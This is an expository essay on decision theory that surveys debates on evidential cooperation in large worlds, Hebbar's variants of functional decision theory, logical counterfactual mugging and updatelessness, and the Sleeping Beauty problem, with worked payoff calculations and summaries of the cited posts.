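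*Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a 2024 list of answers to objections, distinguishes ECL, which involves no bargain, from "acausal trade", in which agents typically simulate each other and do one thing in return for another. In ECL, an agent may help someone who can't help it back. Suppose that Alice's choice influences Bob's, Bob's influences Charlie's and Charlie's influences Alice's, where "influence" includes being evidence. The list's tentative answer is that Alice should help Charlie rather than Bob. One reason is that if Alice adopts the rule of helping whoever influences her, Bob tends to adopt the same rule, which leads him to help Alice.

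In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar says that "forget only" seems more likely than "cut and forget" to lead to behaviour like this, but doesn't explain why. Part of the reason is that ECL concerns agents with *different values*. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for FDT names the action node after the agent's whole model of the world, including the agent's values. The art lover's algorithm therefore can't be the same node as the suffering-reducer's, so *s* is zero for the agents ECL concerns. An agent that only forgets doesn't need the nodes to be the same, because anything upstream that makes the two agents think alike is enough.

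According to the 2024 list, FDT's supporters probably want their theory to recommend cooperating with near-copies. The list cites Kollin's argument that FDT might not recommend this, in which case they may need a new theory.

Failing to do ECL is one of Hebbar's complaints against CDT, but a weaker one than defecting against a twin, because it applies only to people who already find ECL appealing. Hebbar finds it appealing in context but can imagine rejecting it on reflection. Still, ECL has advantages as a test, because it bears more on what humans should do than the twin case does, and an earlier commitment can't take its place, since everyone is born into the situation.

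### Which strangers think alike?

The usual worry about ECL is that any one person's link to a distant stranger must be tiny. The 2024 list replies that small influences add up over many agents. Even if someone has only a slight chance of influencing any particular agent, they almost certainly influence a large number, provided the chances are fairly independent.

This reply works for the game with 2,000 participants, where each has a separate bank account. In a large universe, however, some of the similar agents share your values. If your generosity is evidence that they will be generous too, they also stop serving the values you have in common. Suppose there are *n* agents on each side of Oesterheld's example. Let *d*(same) be the amount by which one agent's choice raises the chance that another with the same values cooperates, and *d*(other) the amount for an agent with different values.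 Being generous pays when

`100 × n × d(other)  >  1 + (n − 1) × d(same)`

When *n* is very large, the 1 hardly matters, *n* cancels, and the condition becomes *d*(other) > *d*(same) / 100. So a large *n* makes up for correlations that are weak in general, but not for correlations that are much weaker with strangers than with the like-minded.

The most serious criticism concerns that comparison. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. DiGiovanni thinks this is a reason to doubt that ECL should change what humans and early AI systems do, and probably what advanced superintelligences do too.

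Jim Buhler had reached a similar conclusion in the 2023 piece *Why I think ECL shouldn’t make you update your cause prio*, which may no longer reflect Buhler's views. Buhler accepts that everyone should in theory engage in ECL, but thinks the required link between two decisions is extremely fragile, because the two agents need compatible decision theories, similar ways of processing evidence, and compatible evidence. A person who hears the same fact in a different mood, or from a different speaker, might respond quite differently.

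In Buhler's next example, Alice after lunch is obviously more likely to share a link with Alice before lunch than with a random superrational agent elsewhere in the universe. Two agents that think alike probably do so because of shared genes, experiences or design, just as two animals that look the same are usually related. A shared origin also shapes what agents value, so Alice's counterparts will either want what she wants, which leaves nothing to trade, or have values she can't predict.

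For simplicity, Buhler treats a link as either existing or not, which makes the argument look more decisive than it is. Alice can be linked far more closely to her earlier self than to a stranger and still have reason to be generous. If the gains are 100 to 1, her link to strangers needs to be only 1% as strong as her link to those who share her values, but if they are 2 to 1, it needs to be half as strong. So the example depends heavily on the figure of 100, which Oesterheld chose for illustration.

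If we don't know what the recipients value, a generous act might have only a 5% chance of serving their values and otherwise do nothing for them. The expected gain then falls from 100 to 5, and the link to strangers must be a fifth as strong as the link to the like-minded. Oesterheld thinks we can get at least weak evidence about what distant agents value, for instance by studying how evolution and culture shape values. Buhler expects that anyone who acts on such guesses is more likely to be a "sucker" than to gain.

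Even agents with good information might not know what counts as cooperating. One player might think the neutral option is to keep a dollar, while another thinks it is to keep a dollar and give one away at no cost. The 2024 list mentions an unpublished argument that differences in the available options make ECL irrelevant, and replies that everyone can make the same abstract commitment to do their best from now on for the combined values of the agents they cooperate with. Oesterheld likewise recommends that all the agents maximize one weighted sum of their values. This would give very different agents the same choice, but it assumes that they all find that commitment the natural one.

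The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) produced some of the research on ECL. Its *Overview* lists work up to 2025 but says ECL is not currently one of CLR's research priorities.

### How knowledge weakens the link

A distant superintelligence might already know what people on Earth have done. According to the 2024 list, our acts would then be fixed from its point of view, and it could no longer influence them by its choice. Hebbar's forgetting step would not remove this knowledge, because it covers only what is downstream of the superintelligence's choice, and our acts are linked to that choice only through something upstream of both. An agent that uses "forget only" would therefore still know our acts and lose this reason to cooperate. To keep it, the agent would need a broader kind of updatelessness that also discards what it has learned about its partners.

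An agent can also screen itself off from the other player by reasoning. In Kollin's version of the prisoner's dilemma, the two players are linked only because neither knows for certain what the ideal theory recommends. Suppose the agent reasons its way to being 99% sure that the ideal theory recommends cooperating. If both approximations are again 90% accurate, its choice now changes the other player's chance of cooperating by only about 6.6 percentage points, down from 64. That is still enough to make cooperating worthwhile with a million dollars at stake, but it would be too little in Hofstadter's 20-person game, which required 13 points. Once the agent is more than about 99.986% sure, it defects against its near-twin too.

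Forgetting doesn't reverse this either, because the ideal theory's recommendation is upstream of the agent's choice. So an agent that conditions can lose its reason to cooperate with a near-twin by becoming certain that an ideal reasoner would cooperate. Exact copies avoid this problem because each copy's choice directly determines what the other does.

### Keeping one link and cutting the other

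Near-twins and logical XOR blackmail with a shared cause have the same graph. An upstream node has one arrow to the agent's action and another to an outcome the agent cares about, and the action and the outcome don't influence each other.

| | Near-twins | Logical XOR blackmail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upstream of both | What an ideal theory recommends | A mathematical fact |
| Outcome at the other end | The other player's choice | Whether the agent dies |
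| Sacrifice | $1,000 | $10 |
| Forget only | Cooperates | Burns the money |
| Cut and forget | Defects | Keeps the money |

The arithmetic is also the same whether the outcome is somebody's decision or a death. An agent that conditions makes the sacrifice whenever the change in probability times the stake exceeds the cost. Keeping the upstream links lets an agent cooperate with near-twins and distant strangers but also makes it burn $10 to no effect, while cutting them prevents both. Is there a rule that would keep the links that support cooperation and drop the ones that lead to useless sacrifices?

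A filter that kept only strong links would keep the wrong ones, because the link in logical XOR blackmail can be perfect, while links to distant strangers are probably very weak. Better self-knowledge doesn't separate the good links from the bad either. An agent that already knows which way it leans keeps its $10 if the shared cause is imperfect, but it also loses its link to the near-twin.

Hedging between the two options doesn't help either. According to the 2024 list, MacAskill and colleagues argue in their "evidentialist's wager" that someone unsure between CDT and EDT should usually follow EDT, because an agent with many correlated counterparts has much more at stake if EDT is right. The same reasoning would lead an agent that mostly believes in cutting to cooperate with distant strangers. But that agent would also burn the $10 if it gave "forget only" more than a 1 in 100,000 chance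 of being correct, because it values its life at $1,000,000, which is 100,000 times as much.

A more promising rule is to keep an upstream link only if the outcome at the other end is a decision. The agent would then cooperate with near-twins, and it would keep its $10 unless its death depended on another agent's choice. Yudkowsky and Soares draw a similar line between predictors, which model the agent's reasoning, and lesions, which don't. But their line concerns how the two things are connected, not only what is at the other end. They point out that if calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, the colour of one doesn't depend on the colour of the other, although both are calculators.

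Suppose two brothers have inherited a strong taste for smoking, and each would pay a lot for the other not to smoke. One of them notices that if he refrained, it would be evidence that his brother will refrain too. The link is to his brother's decision, so under the rule he should keep the link and give up smoking. Yet the link comes from a gene, just as it does in the smoking lesion problem.

To exclude the gene, the rule would have to keep only the part of the correlation that comes from shared reasoning. That is close to moving the action node up to "what agents who reason like this do" and then cutting everything above it. With the node there, an agent can cooperate with its near-twin and still refuse to burn the money. But people's decisions come from temperament as well as reasoning, and as Buhler says, mood affects even how they respond to evidence. If one brother's choice raises the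 chance that the other chooses the same way by 30 percentage points, he has to know how many of those points come from thinking alike and how many from the gene. Neither Hebbar nor Kollin offers a way to work that out.

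## Logical counterfactual mugging: what neither option forgets

"Cut and forget" and "forget only" treat upstream links differently, but an agent using either one forgets only the facts that depend on its own choice and keeps everything else it has learned. This costs it money in a problem called counterfactual mugging.

Vladimir Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, imagines an honest predictor called Omega who has just tossed a fair coin. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks the agent for $100. If it had landed heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on tails. The agent had never heard of this game before the toss and will never meet Omega again.

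```
Before the toss
pay:     0.5 × −$100 + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950
refuse:                                $0

After tails
pay:     −$100
refuse:  $0
```

Before the toss, an agent would commit to paying, even if Omega predicted correctly only 51% of the time. Once the coin has landed tails, the agent gains nothing by paying.

One of Nesov's readers offered a more everyday version. A contest company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize and has two left. You are out, so your friend Bob buys one for you, and it loses. Do you owe Bob $100? Another reader thought so, since the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. Others said the case differs from the original because you have a friendship with Bob to maintain, and because the company would have paid out whether or not you were the sort of person who repays him.

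### When the coin is a digit of pi

Nesov's follow-up, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, replaces the coin with a mathematical fact. Omega has found that the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is 8 and, because 8 is even, asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent that would have paid for an even digit. An agent that hasn't worked out the digit thinks odd and even are equally likely, so a policy of paying again has an expected value of $4,950. Once the agent has worked out the digit, it knows that paying costs $100 and that the prize exists only in a world where pi is a different number.

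Omega's role is harder to make sense of, because if the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what the agent would do on finding it even, and no correct calculation could lead the agent to find that. Nesov has Omega replace the part of the agent's code that computes the digit with the answer "even" and run the rest. He argues that we do the same with the coin when we imagine the agent seeing tails instead of heads.

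A commenter asked whether the agent should also pay if Omega bets on whether 0 is even, and concluded that no objective answer exists to what an agent would do if the digit were different, because it depends on how Omega makes the edit. Nesov replied that Omega can isolate a distant digit of pi because it has little to do with anything else the agent knows, while making 1 even would affect much more. The difficulty disappears if Omega only predicts how the agent would respond to being *told* that the digit is even, since Omega can run the agent on that message.

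In the logical causal graph, the action node is "my algorithm pays when the digit is even". Arrows run from it to Omega's prediction, and from the prediction to the prize. Arrows also run from the digit to Omega's request and to the prize. No arrows lead from the action node to the digit, or to the request, since Omega asks everyone for $100 when the digit is even. An agent that forgets whatever is downstream of its choice therefore still knows the digit. It refuses to pay because it compares losing $100 with losing nothing.

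No arrow leads into the action node, so the agent refuses to pay under all four options. One could add an arrow from the digit to the action node, on the grounds that the agent computes the digit while deciding. The agent would still refuse, because it knows the digit whether or not it erases the arrow.

In *Operationalizing FDT*, Hebbar accepts that this version of FDT pays only when combined with a separate commitment-style updatelessness about logic. EDT and CDT need the same addition, so the case doesn't favor them. But Hebbar grants that the case may make this version of FDT less appealing than a conceivable theory that replaced such commitments entirely.

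### Limited and full updatelessness

The hitchhiker is in the city partly because of what its algorithm does, so an arrow runs from the algorithm to that fact, and the hitchhiker forgets it. No arrow runs from the mugging victim's algorithm to the digit, which would be 8 whatever the victim did, so the victim remembers it.

A *fully updateless* agent doesn't ask which facts depend on its choice. It considers whole policies, each of which assigns an act to everything the agent might learn, and picks the best by the probabilities of some early standpoint:

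`argmax_π E₀(V | my algorithm follows π)`

Here π is a policy (not the number), and E₀ is the expectation at the early standpoint. The agent pays if the digit was uncertain at that standpoint.

| | What the agent has learned | Depends on its choice? | "Cut and forget" and "forget only" | Fully updateless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parfit's hitchhiker | It is in the city | Yes | Pay | Pay |
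| Termite letter | The letter came | Yes | Refuse | Refuse |
| Logical counterfactual mugging | The digit is even | No | Refuse | Pay |

Hebbar's procedure also includes a rule against updating on observations. The rule would cover a coin the agent watches land, but not a digit the agent calculates.

Demski draws a similar distinction in *Two Types of Updatelessness*. In "all-upside" cases, an agent that reasons from the early standpoint does better in the situation it is in. In "mixed-upside" cases such as the mugging, the gains go to other possible selves that the agent no longer believes in. A commenter preferred to say that the mugging victim exists whatever it chooses, while in all-upside cases a different choice can eliminate the situation the agent is in.

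Hebbar's forgetting follows the commenter's line more closely than it follows Demski's. Someone who refuses a fallible blackmailer loses heavily in the situation they are in, and the gains go to possible selves who never received the threat. But the threat depended on their policy, so under Hebbar's version they forget it.

### Paying over a digit you know

The 2012 post *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* gives an argument for paying. Suppose an AI has to write a program that will face the mugging in its place. The AI can't compute the digit, but the program will be able to. The AI decides only whether the program pays, which amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. An AI that assigns probability 1/2 to each outcome accepts, so it writes a program that pays despite having a proof that the digit is even. If the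 AI would itself refuse after learning the digit, it has a reason to rewrite itself now. The post calls this conclusion startling because the program is in effect asked for $100 on the grounds that 2 + 2 = 4.

In Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Omega comes back every week, forever, with the same offer about the same digit. From the early standpoint, each week's offer is as good as the first, so a fully updateless agent always pays. After 100 weeks it has given away $10,000 for the sake of a world that was never possible. Demski describes a principle that would prevent this, under which an agent may stay updateless about any fact for a while but must eventually update on it. It could then pay over new digits but stop paying over old ones. He doesn't firmly endorse the principle, and uses it mainly to show that an updateless agent can easily refuse to learn, in a way that seems bad.

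Demski also presents the opposing case as a dialogue. His opponent says that an updateless agent gives up money only when its own early probabilities justify it, and that an agent that updates will want to turn itself into one that doesn't. Demski answers that the early probabilities may be poor, and that he knows of no theorem showing that updateless agents would leave themselves unchanged. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport later sketched basic results of that kind for several versions of updateless decision theory.

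*Doubts about Updatelessness*, a 2018 post by the LessWrong user Diffractor, objects that the logical version is unfair. Suppose two agents know that the digit is odd. Omega edits both to see what they would do if it were even. In the first agent, the edit reaches every calculation of the digit, so the edited agent believes the digit is even and refuses to pay. In the second, some calculations are hidden too well for Omega to find. The edited agent still believes the digit is odd, realizes that it must be inside Omega's prediction, and pays because the money isn't real. Omega then gives $10,000 to the second agent and nothing to the first, although the two may behave identically in every situation that can actually arise. On this view, an agent that pays over a known digit is trying to control a calculation that Omega runs in the actual world, rather than to help an impossible one.

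### How much to forget

An agent pays only if it judges its policy from a standpoint at which the digit was uncertain. It refuses if it forgets too little, but if it forgets too much, it no longer understands the offer well enough to choose a sensible policy. Demski sees no obvious boundary between too little and too much, and asks what an agent should do if Omega bets on whether some large number is prime. People know many shortcuts for guessing whether a number is prime, and the agent has to decide which of them to forget.

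Suppose the number has 100 digits and looks random. Demski gives no figures, but under the usual stakes Omega pays $10,000 if the number is prime and asks for $100 if it isn't. A policy of paying is then worthwhile if the chance of a prime is above 1 in 101, or about 0.99%.

| What the agent still knows | Chance that the number is prime | Better policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about primes | 50% | Pay |
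| How common primes of that size are | 0.43% | Refuse |
| Also that the last digit is 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 1.1% | Pay |
| Also that the number failed a full test | 0% | Refuse |

The verdict changes with each new piece of knowledge, and "be updateless" doesn't tell the agent which row to use.

With an ordinary coin, a very early standpoint is at least workable. Garrabrant's *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* explains that the agent in the toy models knows all of mathematics from the start. It can write down what to do for each observation, and its later selves can follow the list without thinking. An agent that is still learning mathematics can't write one, so it has to choose a complicated program to run later without understanding what that program will do.

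An agent also can't stay ignorant just by not looking at the answer. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* tried to build an updateless agent from a relative of the logical inductor that assigns probabilities to bit strings before anyone says what the bits mean. It failed because uncertainty about which mathematical theory applies is different from uncertainty about what a computation will output. Diffractor notes that if such an inductor runs for long enough and sees enough of the early digits of pi, it will already be confident of the distant ones.

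The early standpoint can also contain distractions. Demski imagines an agent that initially gave itself a 50% chance of living in a world run by lizards, who reward anyone whose policy is to refuse counterfactual muggings. If the reward is more than $4,950, a fully updateless agent on Earth refuses to pay Omega, even though it now knows the lizards don't exist.

Diffractor suggests choosing the standpoint by updating on everything that stays the same in the predictor's counterfactual, and only then choosing a policy. Suppose Omega pays $2 if a hidden bit is 1, provided the agent would pay $1 if it were 0. The agent can first look at a hint that matches the hidden bit 75% of the time. Always paying is worth $0.50 on average. Paying only when the hint is 1 is worth 0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625, so an agent that ignores the hint expects to earn less. But this holds only if Omega keeps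 the hint fixed when imagining the other value of the hidden bit. The agent therefore has to know how Omega constructs the impossible case, and Nesov's critic said that question had no objective answer.

Yudkowsky doesn't think updatelessness requires ignorance. Commenting on Martín Soto's post *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, he writes that an updateless agent can learn anything, because it responds to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agrees, but replies that the past self still has to decide which later actions may depend on which later information, and that past selves with different beliefs will decide differently.

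Another commenter proposes that agents update on what they compute but not on what they observe, which is close to Hebbar's procedure. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It loses out in logical muggings, but the commenter accepts this because such muggings seem unlikely to be common. Soto expects equivalent situations to arise when agents bargain, since each may gain by committing before it has worked out what the others will do.

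### Does full updatelessness settle whether to cut?

Hebbar asks whether there is any reason to use logical causality instead of a highly updateless EDT. An agent using that EDT might keep its $10 without cutting in logical XOR blackmail, the case that seemed to need cutting most, because it would have chosen that policy before it found the proof.

But this works only if burning the money and dying looked unrelated from the early standpoint. If they already looked linked, the verdict again depends on whether the agent judges policies by conditioning or by cutting. So a fully updateless agent still faces the choice between "cut and forget" and "forget only", but for policies instead of acts.

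An agent could avoid the disagreement by going back so far that it no longer saw any link, but it would also lose the evidential reason to cooperate with near-twins, and perhaps its understanding of Omega's offer.

Going back less far can make conditioning and cutting disagree where they had agreed. An agent that is almost certain what the ideal theory recommends defects against its near-twin whether it conditions or cuts. If it goes back to when it was still unsure of the recommendation, it cooperates if it conditions but still defects if it cuts. The knowledge it discarded had screened off the other player's choice from its own.

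## Sleeping Beauty: why both options stop updating on observations

Hebbar's rule against updating on observations, in *Operationalizing FDT*, is much broader than the forgetting step because it applies whether or not an observation depends on the agent's choice. The rule is meant to stop an agent that chooses for many copies of itself from counting the same evidence twice. The simplest example of this double counting is Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle the philosopher Adam Elga published in 2000.

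On Sunday, researchers put a woman called Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. Beauty knows all this. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to tails?

"Halfers" say the probability of tails is 1/2, because Beauty knew that she would wake up either way. "Thirders" say it is 2/3. They follow the *self-indication assumption* (SIA), which DiGiovanni explains in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* as updating towards a world in proportion to how common your observations are in it. Beauty wakes up like this twice after tails and once after heads, so even odds become 2 to 1 in favor of tails.

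### Counting tails twice

Suppose that every time Beauty wakes, she can bet on tails. She wins $1 if the coin landed tails and loses some amount *L* if it landed heads. After tails she gets the offer twice, so on Sunday a policy of accepting is worth

`0.5 × 2 × $1 − 0.5 × L`

This is positive when *L* is below $2, so she should accept odds of up to 2 to 1.

Now suppose that she follows both SIA and EDT. On waking, she raises the probability of tails to 2/3. She then supposes that she accepts the bet. Her other awakening would go the same way, so she credits her choice with both bets and expects to win $2 if the coin landed tails:

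`2/3 × 2 × $1 − 1/3 × L`

This is positive when *L* is below $4, so she accepts odds of up to 4 to 1. She counts the extra awakening twice, once in the probability and once in the winnings. When *L* is $3, she expects to gain 33 cents by accepting, but the policy of accepting loses an average of 50 cents per run of the experiment.

Counting the extra awakening once, in either place, gives the right odds:

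| | Probability of tails | Bets credited to her choice after tails | Most she will risk to win $1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CDT, updating by SIA | 2/3 | 1 | $2 |
| EDT, not updating | 1/2 | 2 | $2 |
| EDT, updating by SIA | 2/3 | 2 | $4 |
| CDT, not updating | 1/2 | 1 | $1 |

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies general versions of the first two pairings as alternatives to choosing the policy that looks best beforehand.

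The third row exposes Beauty to a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that she accepts one by one but that together guarantee her a loss. DiGiovanni describes one due to the philosopher Rachael Briggs. In a version with convenient numbers, Beauty's first bet, on Sunday, pays her $17 for heads and costs her $14 for tails, so she takes it. On each awakening, she is offered a bet that costs her $19 for heads and pays her $6 for tails. With SIA and EDT, she values this second bet at 2/3 × $12 − 1/3 × $19, or about $1.67, so she takes it too. She loses $2 overall whether the coin landed heads or tails.

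Erasing memories isn't essential. DiGiovanni quotes an example from Paul Christiano, in which an agent gives a mathematical statement a 50% chance of being true and then checks it on a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator shows "true". Suppose that the universe contains many copies of the agent with the same opportunity to bet, and that it cares about their total winnings. If the statement is true, 99% of the copies see "true", and if it is false, 1% do. For a bet that wins $1 if the statement is true and loses *L* if it is false, the average value per copy comes out as:

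```
update, then count copies:  0.99 × 0.99 × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01 × L   (positive if L is below $9,801)
count copies only:          0.5  × 0.99 × $1 − 0.5  × 0.01 × L   (positive if L is below $99)
```

Christiano thinks that the agent should obviously bet as if it were 99% confident, which is what the second line recommends.

### Why both options have the problem

Hebbar attributes the double count to letting one decision "take credit" for the actions of many agents. FDT allows this as much as EDT does. In a logical causal graph of Beauty's problem, the action node is "my algorithm accepts the bet on waking", with an arrow to what she does at each awakening. No arrows lead into the node, so cutting changes nothing. Forgetting doesn't help either. Beauty wakes up whatever her algorithm outputs, so her being awake is not downstream of her choice, and she keeps that knowledge and updates on it.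 If she updates by SIA, she accepts odds of 4 to 1 under both "cut and forget" and "forget only".

Hebbar thinks it remotely possible that FDT has an elegant solution, but doesn't see one, and adopts the evidentialist remedy instead. The agent never updates on observations, so it keeps its initial probabilities for empirical matters, though it may update to some extent on logical arguments.

An agent that doesn't update on observations can still respond to what it sees. It asks what would happen if its algorithm accepted bets *on seeing "true"*. A false statement rarely produces that display, so the policy rarely loses money. An agent with no copies will therefore risk up to $99 to win $1, as if it had updated to 99%, even though it still gives the statement a 50% chance. Not updating mostly leads to the same behavior as updating or, in Hebbar's phrase, "adds up to normality".

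A milder rule would exclude only the worlds in which nobody makes your observations. Philosophers call this the self-sampling assumption with a minimal reference class. It leaves Beauty at 1/2, because someone in her position exists after either result. But Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, constructs a variant in which evidential agents accept a sure loss whether they are halfers or thirders. Two Beauties share a bank account. One can wake only in a white room and the other only in a black room. With probability 1/4 there is only a white room, with probability 1/4 only a black one, and with probability 1/2 both. A Beauty who wakes in a white room rules out "only black", which raises the probability of two rooms from 1/2 to 2/3. If she also assumes that the other Beauty bets as she does, she will accept odds of up to 4 to 1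 on there being two rooms, when only odds below 2 to 1 are profitable. A Beauty who doesn't update at all accepts only the profitable odds.

### What the patch costs

Hebbar points out a drawback of not updating on observations. An agent can update on the answer to 27 − 25 if it works it out in its head, because it has followed a logical argument, but not if it reads the same answer off a calculator, because that is an observation. Hebbar calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and doesn't know whether a better way exists. The boundary is hard to apply to a long calculation on paper, which alternates between thinking and reading what one has just written.

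The boundary also fails to prevent double counting. Suppose that two copies of an agent each try to prove a different conjecture, that each conjecture has an independent 50% chance of being true, and that a copy finds a proof whenever its conjecture is true. A copy that succeeds now thinks there is a 50% chance that both conjectures are true, and it can bet that they are. If it also assumes that the other copy would bet the same way after succeeding, it counts two winners if both are true and one loser if only its own is, so it will risk up to $2 to win $1. Before either copy started work, the policy was profitable only at better than even odds. This is Conitzer's case with proofs in place of rooms, and the agent has updated only on its own reasoning. Hebbar's suggestion that the agent might be partly updateless about logic too could address this, but the post doesn't say how updateless it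 should be.

Hebbar also finds forgoing the update "philosophically suspicious" and says it has other strange consequences, but gives no examples. Hebbar's name for the rule, "L-zombie anthropics", suggests one. An L-zombie, or logical zombie, is a mind that exists as an algorithm but nobody ever runs. It would reason just as you do and conclude that it exists. An agent that never updates on its experiences can't use them to rule out being an L-zombie.

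One commenter on Hebbar's post asked what was unfortunate about this. The commenter called probabilities a "lossy abstraction" from decisions and said an agent can easily avoid double counting by not updating. This seems right if probabilities matter only for choosing acts, since Beauty bets correctly without deciding how likely tails is now. Not updating looks worse to someone who also wants beliefs to describe the world.

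DiGiovanni is in the second group and would rather keep updating. Otherwise, someone unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT would have to adjust how much they update according to how much they trust each theory, and DiGiovanni finds it bizarre for beliefs about the world to depend on that. Beauty can avoid the Dutch book by committing on Sunday to take only the first bet. If she didn't commit, she really does think tails more likely when she wakes, and DiGiovanni sees no reason for her to judge the second bet from her Sunday standpoint. This position is consistent, but DiGiovanni also thinks that paying in XOR blackmail is defensible for an agent that made no prior commitment, so the position is little help to anyone who adopted forgetting in order to refuse to pay.

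Not updating can also make an agent undercount losses. DiGiovanni adapts a case from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in which ten people share a room. If a fair coin lands heads, one of them, chosen at random, gets a red jacket. If it lands tails, all ten do. Everyone in red can accept a bet that pays, say, $5 for heads and costs $1 for tails. If everyone in red accepts, the group gains $5 after heads and loses $10 after tails, so it loses money on average. But an agent that still gives heads a 50% chance after seeing its red jacket, and considers only its own bet, expects to gain $2 and accepts.

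To refuse, such an agent has to give its choice enough credit for what the other nine do. If accepting raises each of their chances of accepting by *d*, it should count a loss of $1 + $9*d* after tails, and it refuses when *d* is above 4/9. This favors "forget only" when the ten merely think alike, because an agent that cuts gives itself credit only for others who run the very same algorithm. (Either agent could also refuse by treating its place among the ten as a matter of chance, so that after heads it gets the jacket one time in ten. It would then need a view about how likely it was to be each person.)

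### What is left for forgetting to do

The hitchhiker knows that it is in the city because it can see the city. If it never updates on observations, it has nothing to forget, and it pays the driver even under "plain conditioning". For observed facts, Hebbar's four options therefore reduce to two, cutting and not cutting. Forgetting still matters for facts that the agent has deduced. If the hitchhiker had studied the driver's method and deduced that she would rescue it, it would need to forget that deduction before deciding whether to pay.

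The termite letter is also an observation, so even a trustworthy letter can no longer put an agent into XOR blackmail, and only a proof could.

The new rule also creates disagreements where the two options used to agree. When the driver judged her passengers by a general trait such as a strict upbringing, an agent using either option refused to pay, because it still knew that it was in the city. Under the new rule it can't use that knowledge. If the driver is 99% accurate, an agent that uses "forget only" again compares an expected loss of $10,990 for paying with $990,000 for refusing, so it pays. An agent that uses "cut and forget" holds its chance of rescue fixed, so it sees only the money it would lose by paying, and refuses. The two options disagree in the same way about the transparent boxes filled by a good psychologist.

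A distant superintelligence that updates on what it observed people on Earth do loses its evidential reason to cooperate with them. If it never updates on that observation, it has this reason under "forget only" but not under "cut and forget". Not updating therefore makes forgetting necessary in fewer cases and makes cutting matter in more.

### Why not go back to CDT?

A CDT agent can update by SIA and still bet correctly, as the first row of the table shows. Hebbar calls it very unfortunate that EDT and FDT can't do the same, and asks why one shouldn't adopt CDT with ordinary physical causes. The answer is a list of cases, including Newcomb's problem, the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, and the "best-of-3 problem".

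The last of these is a harsher version of the case in which three identical copies of a deterministic agent can each press a button. The agent still gets $1,000 if at least two copies press, but it now loses $1 for every copy that presses, rather than only when exactly one does. Under both "cut and forget" and "forget only", one action node determines all three acts, so the agent compares gaining $997 if all three press with gaining nothing if none do, and it presses.

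A CDT agent holds the other two copies fixed and asks what its own press would add:

| Other copies that press | Effect of pressing |
| --- | --- |
| None | −$1 |
| One | +$999 |
| Both | −$1 |

Only the middle row favors pressing, and identical deterministic copies can never be in that row, so the agent doesn't press. Updating doesn't help, because the problem isn't uncertainty about which copy it is. In the milder version, a CDT agent that expected the other copies to press would be indifferent, whereas here it would want to save its dollar.

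A commenter replied that CDT can endorse the best policy if the copies are able to randomize precisely and independently. Suppose each presses with probability *p*. The chance that exactly one of the other two presses is 2*p*(1 − *p*), so pressing changes the expected payoff by

`2p(1 − p) × $1,000 − $1`

This is zero at *p* ≈ 0.9995, which also gives the highest expected payoff, about $997. A CDT agent following that policy is indifferent between pressing and not pressing, so it has no reason to change. An agent that never presses has no reason to change either. The commenter conceded that never pressing is the more robust policy, since any copy that departs from it loses a dollar.

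The commenter was relying on a theorem that Jessica Taylor proved in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy* (2016). It covers agents that respond only to their current observation, with no memory of earlier ones, in problems where any predictor works by running a copy of the agent. Suppose the agent becomes slightly more likely to choose some act when it makes a certain observation. The effect on its expected payoff is the sum of the gains from that act in each situation where it might make the observation, each multiplied by how often it expects to be in that situation. SIA assigns probabilities in proportion to those frequencies. So if a CDT agent using SIA preferred a different act, shifting towards that act would improve the policy, and the policy couldn't have been the best. The converse is false, because never pressing the button is far from the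 best policy even though no small change improves it. A commenter traced the result to a 1997 paper by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein.

The theorem weakens another of Hebbar's complaints. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a copy of the agent, a CDT agent may be that copy. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that it is the copy, and it cares about the real agent's winnings. It then one-boxes, because one-boxing gains the real agent $1,000,000 if it is the copy and loses $1,000 if it is real. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer extend the theorem in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) to predictors and other players that don't run exact copies, as long as their behavior varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities.

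Hebbar replied to the commenter that the agent in the best-of-3 problem is deterministic. Cooper and colleagues confirm that this matters with an example. An agent may pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated it and put $3 in whichever box the simulated copy didn't take, or in a random box if the copy took neither. An agent that can randomize independently of its copy profits on average by choosing a box at random. If the two must always act alike, any box the agent takes is empty, so it does best to take neither. But a CDT agent that thinks it might be the real one will still pay for a box, because it treats the copy's choice as fixed and expects to do better by choosing differently.
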